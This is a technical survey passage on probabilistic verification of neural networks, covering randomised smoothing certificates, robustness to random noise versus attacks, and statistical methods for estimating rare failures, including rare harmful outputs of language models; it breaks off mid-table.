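Larger networks hardly slowed the algorithm down. With four inputs, it handled networks with a single layer of up to 10,000 units and networks with ten layers of ten units. But Boetius and colleagues point out that the larger networks predicted income no better than the small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. A harder task could produce more complicated boundaries and longer running times. Image classifiers have far too many inputs for the algorithm, since even a small CIFAR-10 photograph requires 3,072.

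### Better-placed cuts

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to decide where to cut a box, rather than halving it regardless of where the boundary lies. The program draws random points in the most probable undecided box and discards most of those whose outputs are far from the limit that the property sets. It then fits a regression tree to the remaining points, and the tree divides the box into pieces with similar outputs. The program uses CROWN to try to prove each piece safe or unsafe, and the proved pieces are the "probabilistic hulls" of the title. An unlucky sample wastes time but cannot make a bound wrong, because the samples only determine where to cut.

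For nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, this method produced lower and upper bounds 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart and took 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a sound tool that handles only ReLU networks, produced bounds 4.6 to 12.0 points apart and took 145 to 747 seconds, though it could not use the graphics processor. The violation rates are not comparable with those in the table above, because the input distribution differs and because Li and colleagues describe the property as a ban on recommending "clear of conflict".

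They also report that branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine networks. But they tested a basic version that always halves the longest side, so this is weak evidence against the full algorithm by Boetius and colleagues.

The bounds can still be loose for networks with more inputs. Li and colleagues tested two controllers that land a simulated rocket, each with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, on two safety properties each. The gap between the upper and lower bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points with the new method and from 36 to 83 with ProbStar. The new method took less than three minutes per run, but both tools ignored pieces with a probability below 0.1%, which limits how tight the bounds can become.

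### When only the mean and covariance are known

Engineers often know the mean of a disturbance and how much it varies, but not its full distribution. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) derive a sound bound from the mean and covariance alone. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, a random input with d coordinates lies within √(d/ε) standard deviations of the mean with probability at least 1 − ε. If the network is safe on the whole ellipsoid of inputs within that distance, then the violation probability p is at most ε.

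Proving that every input in an ellipsoid gives a safe output is a strict verification problem, which Fazlyab and colleagues simplify. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = yz. Their method searches for a weighted sum of such constraints that rules out every unsafe output. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The method needs no splitting, but it can fail to certify a safe ellipsoid.

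The method needs a large ellipsoid because it does not assume a particular input distribution. With five inputs and ε = 1%, the ellipsoid must extend 22.4 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.9 if the inputs are known to be Gaussian. The ellipsoid must also exclude every violation, however rare. In the braking example, the mean is 15 metres and 15 metres per second, and the nearest edge of the flaw is about 2.3 standard deviations away. Even a perfect verifier could therefore prove only p ≤ 39% this way, although the true value is 0.1%.

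A characteristic function, by contrast, determines the whole distribution. For a random input x, it gives the average of exp(i t·x) at every frequency vector t. The characteristic function after a linear layer Wx + b is the old function evaluated at Wᵀt and multiplied by exp(i t·b). This works even for distributions that have no finite mean. ReLUs have no such simple formula, and recovering a probability at the end requires a numerical Fourier inversion. Li and colleagues describe the output of one such method, published by Pilipovsky and colleagues in 2023, as an estimate of the safe probability. Turning that estimate into a sound bound would require a proven limit on the numerical errors.

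### Replacing proofs about boxes with samples

ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes as well, but it does not prove anything about them. It runs the network on 3,500 random points in each box. If all of them satisfy the property, it labels the box safe, and if all violate it, unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

A box labelled safe may contain violations on up to 0.5% of its volume, and the claim that no such box exceeds this limit holds with 99.9% confidence over the verifier's samples. If more than 0.5% of a box violates the property, the probability that 3,500 random points all miss the violations is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Even with 10,000 boxes, the probability of at least one such mistake is below 0.03%.

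A "safe" box can therefore contain a region where the network always fails. In the braking example, 3,500 random points from the whole square miss the flawed corner with probability 0.999³⁵⁰⁰, or about 3%. When they do, ε-ProVe would label the entire square safe, and its guarantee would still be correct, because the flaw covers only 0.1% of the square.

The permitted violations also affect the bound on p. If the 3.61% for N4,3 is the share of inputs outside the boxes labelled safe, the true violation rate could be up to half a percentage point higher, or about 4.1%.

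Marzari and colleagues designed ε-ProVe to locate safe regions, which sampling the whole input space cannot do. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, it found 545 regions in about a minute, covering 64.7% of the input space. An estimate from a million random samples put the safe share at 67.6%. A sound verifier would probably struggle with so many inputs. For two other networks, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe, and a strict verifier confirmed there were no violations.

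### Replacing proofs about ReLUs with samples

Bound propagation gives loose final bounds when the proven ranges for the inputs of ReLUs are too wide. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, runs the network on random points and replaces each proven range with the smallest and largest input recorded for that ReLU. The rest of the calculation is the same as in CROWN.

For example, a simple version of the guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, the resulting bounds hold on at least 99.9% of the region. An attacker could look for an input in the remaining 0.1%.

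A stronger version covers every input in the region. It widens each sampled range using a formula from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. The amount of widening depends on the gaps between the most extreme sampled values, since a large gap suggests that the true extreme lies further out. If all the widened ranges are correct, a strict conclusion follows, such as "no change within this radius alters the class". The stated confidence that they are all correct assumes that the values near the end of each range follow a particular type of distribution, and the formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. A network with a very narrow spike could violate the distribution assumption without any sign of this in the sample.

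The network with two inputs and four ReLUs has an output that ranges from −33 to 18.89. CROWN gives bounds of −42 and 24.3, and the stronger version of PT-LiRPA gives −34.9 and 24.3. When Marzari and colleagues applied the extrapolation directly to the output, without linear bounds, the upper limit was 18.83, just below the true maximum. The linear bounds are loose enough to make up for such small errors, but this is not guaranteed in every case.

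In tests on seven image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. Marzari and colleagues also computed the exact range of each of the ten outputs for one image and one network, and every range from PT-LiRPA contained the exact one. This is encouraging, but one image is too few to confirm a 99% confidence level.

### Controllers with memory

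A recurrent network acts on a hidden state that summarises its history. If a verifier encloses the possible hidden states in a box, the box usually also contains impossible states, and violations at those states are false alarms. RNN-ProVe, a sampling method by Marzari and Marchesini, uses a trained classifier to discard impossible states and reports the share of the remaining states that lead to a bad action.

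The classifier makes the estimate much more accurate. For an agent that moves around a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles, an exact calculation found that 1.44% of the possible hidden states led to a collision. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% from a million draws in 0.03 seconds, while sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%. The exact method took 223 seconds for this agent, whose hidden state has four numbers, and 1,051 seconds for an agent with eight. It did not finish within 45 minutes for an agent with twelve. RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% for that agent, with a stated error of at most 2.6 percentage points at 99% confidence.

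This result is a statistical estimate, not a sound bound, and its stated error may be too small. The stated error includes the classifier's error rate, about 1.6% for the largest agent, which assumes that the classifier's mistakes can shift the result by at most that much. They could shift it by more because the classifier accepted only 12.7% of the random hidden states. If it misclassifies 1.6% of all the states drawn, up to 13% of the accepted ones could be impossible, and the estimated collision rate could be off by a similar amount.

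## Robustness against all perturbations and against most of them

The bounds described so far mostly concern how often a network fails on random inputs. For image classifiers, engineers often fix one image and ask whether small changes to it can alter the network's decision. Papers use "probabilistic robustness" for two different guarantees. Randomised smoothing proves that no change within a radius alters the decision, and the only uncertainty comes from the verifier's sampling. In the more usual sense, a network can be probabilistically robust even if harmful changes exist, as long as random noise rarely produces one.

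### A majority vote under noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier f into one whose prediction provably stays the same within some radius of an input. Given an image x with pixel values from 0 to 1, the method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs f on the noisy copy, and repeats this with new noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose under this noise.

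Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class A. If p_A is above one half, g returns A for every image within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

from x. Distances here are ordinary straight-line distances. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so a vote share of 99% with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

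The proof asks how quickly the vote could turn. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance t, so that the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The verifier knows only that f assigns A to a share p_A of the original cloud. Of all the networks with that share, the one that loses the most votes assigns A to exactly those noisy copies that the move makes rarer. These lie on the side away from the attacker's direction, so the worst network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. (The formal argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart.)

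Along the direction of the move, the noise has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If A holds a share p_A of the original cloud, the flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the image by t brings it t closer to the boundary, and A keeps more than half of the votes until the image gets there. With any other network that has the same share, A keeps at least as many votes, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) holds for all of them. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote share alone, because the network with the flat boundary changes its vote just beyond this one.

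Brau and colleagues reach the same result through the Lipschitz condition. Smoothing guarantees that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most t/σ when the image moves by t. The share p_A falls to one half when Φ⁻¹(p_A) reaches zero, so the image must move by at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A) before that happens. Networks that are Lipschitz by design limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Smoothing works for any f, because it limits the sensitivity of the network as a whole by averaging its outputs.

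Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certification program estimates it. It draws 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely winning class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's share. If the bound is above one half, the program reports the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class. At 99.9% confidence, the vote share is then at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.9931%. Φ⁻¹ of that share is 3.81, so the radius is about 1.9. Within this radius, an attacker could shift 1,000 pixel values by 15 brightness levels out of 255, and the guarantee covers every such change. The remaining 0.1% is the probability that an unlucky sample made the reported radius too large. If f had assigned 1,000 of the copies to other classes, the radius would be about 1.1.

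### Changing the model instead of verifying it

Proving that f itself is robust is an NP-complete problem in general, but certifying g takes only enough runs to estimate one number. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because g is a different function. The certificate does not rule out an error in f right next to x, so a user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote g instead of f.

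A deployed system can only approximate g because it takes a finite number of votes. The prediction program by Cohen and colleagues therefore abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't make it return a wrong class more often than its stated error probability, but can make it abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. That may be enough for the attack to succeed if an abstention stops a production line or hands control back to a driver.

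The method also needs fresh noise that the attacker can't predict. A statement about random noise can yield a guarantee against deliberate changes because the defender adds the noise.

### Computing time and accuracy

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes on one graphics processor. They certified 500 of the 50,000 images in the standard validation set. Certifying all of them at that speed would take about two months. Predicting a class without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes.

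More votes add little to the radius. With σ = 0.5, a million unanimous votes raise it only from 1.9 to 2.2. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million votes, even if all of them agreed. A larger radius therefore requires more noise, which hides more of the image and reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report the following results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with at least the stated radius.

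| Radius | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The base classifier must also learn to classify noisy images, since ordinary networks are not trained on them. Cohen and colleagues added noise of the same strength to the training images, but this helps only up to a point. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

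Smoothing certifies one image at a time. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the error rate over the whole input distribution when an attacker can change every input within a certain radius. The classifier takes a vote over random weights as well as noisy inputs, and the proof extends PAC-Bayes bounds, which use training data to limit how large a network's error rate can be. Both the bound and the radius depend on how much each layer's weights can amplify its input, so training includes a penalty that reduces this amplification.

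### The dimension barrier

The radius formula does not contain the number of pixels, which makes smoothing usable on large images. But this advantage disappears if the guarantee has to cover all changes up to a fixed limit in each pixel value, as in most of the image problems in the verification competition. Changing all d values of an image by c moves it a distance of c√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and √d is 388. The radius of 1.9 therefore covers a change of only 0.005 in every value, or 1.25 brightness levels out of 255.

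Robustness research often targets changes of up to 8 brightness levels per value. Changing every value by that much moves the image by 12.2, so even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white, and noise that strong would leave hardly anything of the picture.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other ways of measuring a change. Laplace noise, for example, gives a guarantee for changes whose sizes add up to no more than some limit. When the limit is instead on the change to each value, no independent noise does much better than Gaussian noise, as a simple example shows. A base classifier could look only at the average brightness of the image and return A below some threshold. The average of 150,528 independent noise values is almost exactly Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each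 one, and its standard deviation is 388 times smaller than σ. If the threshold gives A 99% of the votes, raising every value by slightly more than 2.33σ/388, or 0.6% of σ, turns the majority against A. A verifier that uses only the vote share can't rule out that f is such a classifier.

Higher resolution does not by itself weaken the guarantee for each value. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so an image with four times as many pixels on each side can tolerate four times as much noise. The distance R then grows as fast as √d. The guarantee for each value is limited because smoothing certifies only a small fraction of the noise level, and the noise must be low enough to keep the image recognisable.

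### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues compared smoothing with networks that are Lipschitz by design and with their own method, ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"). The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet. A diffusion model, which is an image generator, removes the noise from each image before it reaches the vision transformer. LipNeXt is a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters. A dash means the comparison has no figure.

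| Method | Runs per image | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 56.1% | 53.6% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| Smoothing, vision transformer | 10,000 | – | 55.2% | 51.6% | 48.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ProxC, ResNet-50 | 51 | 48.5% | 41.7% | 28.0% | – |
| ProxC, vision transformer | 51 | – | 47.0% | 34.0% | – |

These figures probably understate what smoothing can do at small radii, because the noise level was 0.5 throughout. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues did slightly better with the same type of network and half the noise. The ProxC figures also mean something different from the others, because its certificates may be wrong for some images.

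ProxC learns to imitate the computationally intensive certificate from 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It first runs smoothing on these images and records which ones smoothing fails to certify. It then adds noise to each image once and records the score that the network gives to the predicted class. Finally, it sets the lowest score threshold at which it would approve few enough of the uncertified images. For a new image, ProxC adds noise once, runs the network and approves the prediction if the score is above the threshold. It still needs 50 runs to determine the predicted class, so the overall saving is a factor of 39.

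ProxC's marginal guarantee limits the approval of flipped predictions to 5%. It covers attacked images even though the calibration images were clean, because the approval test runs on a noisy copy of the image. The probability of approval is therefore a smoothed quantity, and the theorem about votes limits how much an attacker can raise it. To keep the approval rate below 5% under attack at a radius of 0.14, ProxC must keep it below 2.7% on clean images. At a radius of 0.5, the rate on clean images must stay below 0.4%, which explains why ProxC approves so much less there.

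At a radius of 0.75 the limit would be 0.08%, and 500 calibration images can't establish a rate that low. A version of ProxC that runs the network 20,000 times on each calibration image avoids this problem. It certified 38.9% of the images at that radius with the vision transformer, while smoothing certified 59.8%. (These percentages include images with a wrong but stable prediction.)

On one calibration set, ProxC's error rate for the vision transformer was 5.8% without any perturbation. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds only on average. The error rate can also be higher for some classes than for others, and an attacker who can choose which images to attack would choose images from the classes with higher error rates. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which images need the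 smoothing certificate, which takes more computation. When used to decide this, ProxC passes every image it rejects to smoothing. This combination certified 72% of images at a radius of 0.14, slightly more than smoothing alone, and used an average of 829 runs per image.

### When most perturbations are harmless

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks make tradeoffs to protect against an attacker, but many systems don't face one. Mangal and colleagues proposed probabilistic robustness for such systems in 2019. They argued that local robustness is too strong, because it counts a violation even if the input would almost never occur in practice, and also too weak, because it covers only the inputs someone chose to check. Requiring local robustness at every possible input would be impossible to satisfy, because a classifier with two classes has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of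 that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

Their own definition, which concerns pairs of nearby inputs, is hard to test because two randomly drawn photographs are almost never close together. The algorithm they proposed would first use the network's weights to find a region containing all pairs that might violate the requirement, then sample within it. They had not yet tested the algorithm, and it would give an estimate rather than a bound.

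Later work usually fixes an input and draws random changes to it. The zero-violation bound then applies directly, so if 13,800 random changes all prove harmless, they again show with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.1% of such changes are harmful. This method takes fewer runs than a smoothing certificate with 100,000 votes, works for any network and doesn't reduce its accuracy.

A guarantee of this kind can also cover much larger disturbances. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves a 224 by 224 colour image by a distance of about 97. No useful classifier can withstand every change of that size, because an attacker could use one to repaint a sixteenth of the picture from black to white and so replace the object in it. But we can reasonably require a classifier to withstand nearly all random noise of this strength, and this may be the more relevant requirement for a camera in poor light.

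Mu and Lim object to the extra thresholds, and also to the fact that the usual definitions can count a prediction as robust even if it was wrong. But they find the measures of strict robustness unsatisfactory too. A handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within the radius, which is too many to test. The share of images that survive a known attack overestimates robustness, the share with a certificate underestimates it, and the gap between the two is often large.

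Their alternative, tower robustness, is named after the tower law of probability, which states that the average of group averages equals the overall average. It has an exact statistical test. It averages over images and changes together, which avoids a separate threshold for each image but can't distinguish scattered failures from concentrated ones, as with the two braking networks.

### Training for one aim or the other

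In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods to find out which produce networks that withstand random noise. They trained 229 networks with ten architectures on seven image datasets. The next table shows results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The last two columns show how often the network still classifies an image correctly after every pixel value is randomly changed by up to 0.03 or 0.12, counting only images it classifies correctly without noise.

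| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under AutoAttack | Survives noise up to 0.03 | Survives noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| On the worst random changes | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| Against attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

A network can therefore withstand 99% of random changes and still fail on every image under attack. The method in the third row, from Robey and colleagues, draws many random changes for each training image and minimises the average loss over the worst of them. The resulting network was correct on 33% of the images under one attack, but on none under a different attack. The 46.3% in the last row could also fall if someone found a better attack.

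Adversarial training, which trains the network on successful attacks, gave the highest survival rates under noise in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target random noise alone.

Their measure favours this conclusion because it excludes images that the network misclassifies without noise. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, this is 93% after training with random noise and 84% after adversarial training. An engineer who expects only mild noise and no attacker should prefer the network trained with random noise, which also took a tenth of the time to train. For noise up to 0.12, the share is 80% after adversarial training and 66% after training with uniform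 noise, but training with Gaussian noise also reaches 80%.

Robey and colleagues included misclassified images when computing their scores. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a mistake, since a stable wrong answer is of no use. But excluding those images altogether lets a network raise its score by misclassifying difficult images, as the multiplication shows.

Adversarial training also helps less with changes that do not resemble noise. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with simulated fog. In the thickest fog, an ordinary network classified 77% of the images correctly and an adversarially trained one 44%. Small differences in the noise can also matter. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after the noisy images were compressed as JPEGs.

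### How close the nearest error is

High survival rates under noise and complete failure under attack are compatible because of the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers near an image is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and this part has standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of pixels. If a share μ of noisy copies crosses the boundary, its distance from the image must be

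−σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of one in a million, this distance is 4.75σ. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√d, because it has a component in each of the d dimensions. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about 388σ, so the nearest error is about 80 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise rarely causes an error because almost all of its length is in irrelevant directions, but an attacker can move straight toward the nearest error.

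The same calculation shows why noise-trained networks fail in PRBench. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017. If 1% of noisy copies cross a flat boundary, the boundary is 0.04 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if the boundary depends on all of them about equally, an attacker can reach it by changing each value by 0.0007, about a fortieth of the maximum noise.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network made errors 1% of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most images were close to the predicted relationship. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

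The formula can be far off for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A low error rate under noise therefore does not guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest error.

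The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does give a maximum distance to an error, but measured from the noisy copies rather than the clean image. If a network errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for errors of any shape, because a flat boundary keeps the copies as far from errors as possible. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, noisy copies are typically 5.5 away from the clean image, but at least half of them are within 0.23 of an error.

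No such theorem holds for the clean image itself. A network could in principle err only on unusually long noise, so that every error is at least as far from the clean image as a typical noisy copy is. Ford and colleagues found one exception to their rule, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. It resists small changes to each pixel, apparently by rounding pixels to black or white. Under Gaussian noise, however, it gave 78% correct answers, compared with 97% for an ordinary network, so neither kind of robustness guarantees the other.

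### With and without an attacker

If nobody manipulates the input, an error 4.75σ away that noise triggers once in a million times may be an acceptable risk, depending on how often the system runs and how serious a failure would be. Such a network cannot be certified against all perturbations at any radius above 4.75σ, although noise of 80 times that length is almost always harmless.

The error rate under random noise must be extremely low to offer much protection against an attacker who can change the input. Ford and colleagues calculate that, for noise with σ = 0.6, the rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the nearest error more than 5 away under the flat-boundary formula. Confirming such a rate by sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without an error, and even that would guarantee nothing about the clean image. Smoothing has the same problem because its radius also depends on Φ⁻¹.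 To reach a given radius with a feasible number of runs, it must use more noise, which lowers accuracy.

Random noise is still a useful first test of a defence. Ford and colleagues examined several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had later broken, and none had improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. This test takes a few thousand runs and needs no attack, so the developers could have noticed the problem before publication. But passing it is weak evidence of security, as the noise-trained networks in PRBench show.

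The only guarantees available for a system under attack are those that cover every change within a radius. Smoothing, Lipschitz networks and strict verifiers provide such guarantees, but only for small radii. They also assume that the attacker starts from a genuine input and changes it only slightly, so they do not cover an attacker who can submit an entirely different input.

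## Failures too rare to sample

Even without an attacker, a failure that hardly ever appears in testing can occur every day in use. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁷ and handles a billion queries a day. It will give about 100 dangerous answers a day, yet a test of a million queries has a 90% chance of finding none. At 95% confidence, a test that finds none shows only that the failure probability is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would allow 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Certifying a bound of 10⁻⁷ at the same confidence takes about 30 million queries without a failure, and no black-box method can certify an arbitrary model with far fewer.

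Researchers can estimate the probability of a very rare failure with much less computation than direct sampling needs. They can make failures more frequent in the sample and correct for the change, approach failures in stages, extrapolate from near misses, or calculate the probability directly from the network's weights. All of these methods assume something about where the failures lie, so they usually give estimates rather than bounds.

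### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. Each failure then counts with the weight P(x)/Q(x), so a failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate from n draws is

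p̂ = (1/n) × (sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all draws x that fail).

This is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original distribution can.

For example, suppose the error z of a sensor follows a standard bell curve, and a controller fails whenever z is above 5. The true p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling finds on average one failure in about 3.5 million draws. If the proposal is the same bell curve centred on 5, half of the draws fail. P and Q are densities here because z is continuous, and the weight is exp(12.5 − 5z), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at z = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at z = 6. The estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 8% of p. Plain sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same accuracy.

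Good proposals are harder to find for long inputs and outputs, because the weight of a text is the product of one probability ratio for each token, or word fragment. If the original model's and the proposal's probabilities differ by 10% on each of 100 tokens, the weight can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A few draws may then dominate the estimate.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score that measures how close an input is to failure. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, 10⁻⁹ is nine steps of 0.1:

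1. Draw 10,000 random inputs, run the network on each, and find the score that a tenth of them exceed.
2. Discard the inputs below this level and copy the others until there are 10,000 again.
3. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting every change that takes it below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like original inputs above the level.
4. Find the score that a tenth of the new inputs exceed, and repeat until the level reaches failure.

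If the copies in step 3 end up nearly independent, the final estimate has a standard error of about 9%. With 100 changes per copy, this takes about 8 million runs. Plain sampling would take about 120 billion.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multilevel splitting, a method dating from 1951, to neural networks. They preferred it to importance sampling, which works poorly when inputs have many dimensions. For an image classifier, their score is the highest output for any other class minus the output for the original class, so the decision changes when the score reaches zero.

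If a network has no violations, the levels keep approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report p = 0. They describe this zero as only a statistical estimate. It doesn't prove that the strict property holds, whereas any violation the method finds disproves it.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses splitting to test whether the failure probability p is below a critical level, with guarantees for finite sample sizes. Guarantees for splitting generally assume that the copied samples behave like fresh, independent draws, which is hard to check for a large network.

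### Rare outputs over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024) extended the problem to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict neural networks' behaviour from their internal structure. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token. The inputs were random strings of tokens drawn from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of code. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens and asked how often the model would choose each one.

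The reference probabilities came from running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion), and the tests used only tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had only 2¹⁶ runs (65,536), so plain sampling would usually have missed the token. Even the reference values are rough at the lower end, where 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling, drawing more of the inputs likely to produce the token. The other two extrapolated from the network's activations (its internal numbers) on ordinary inputs. The better of those two split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent. With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no actual run did.

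Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

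The ranking of methods also depends on how one scores errors. Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Since importance sampling sometimes returned zero, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. A developer facing an unknown risk would not have those.

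*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster cannot lower its expected loss by reporting anything other than its honest estimate. The paper also applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, the recombination method could win because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful in a safety audit, but it does not make any particular estimate an upper bound. The new method's weakness is that it samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary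 activations, and that fit may be wrong in the tail.

Single tokens are a convenient test case, but a developer could filter out a dangerous one. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead studied whole responses that waste computing time by being extremely long or repetitive. Their method uses a separate, open model to turn random numbers into prompts, then applies multilevel splitting, scoring each response by its length or repetitiveness. It requires no access to the tested model beyond its responses. They ran it on ten open-weight models and, for response length only, on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations.

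With so few evaluations, the estimate is rough. For example, two levels with 100 runs each could estimate a probability of 1% with a relative standard error of at least 42%. The prompts are also strings of tokens that need not resemble anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the probabilities to compare models, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

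A language model that draws its answers at random can have rare failures even on a fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. They compared one answer per request, made of the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 random answers. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

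| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
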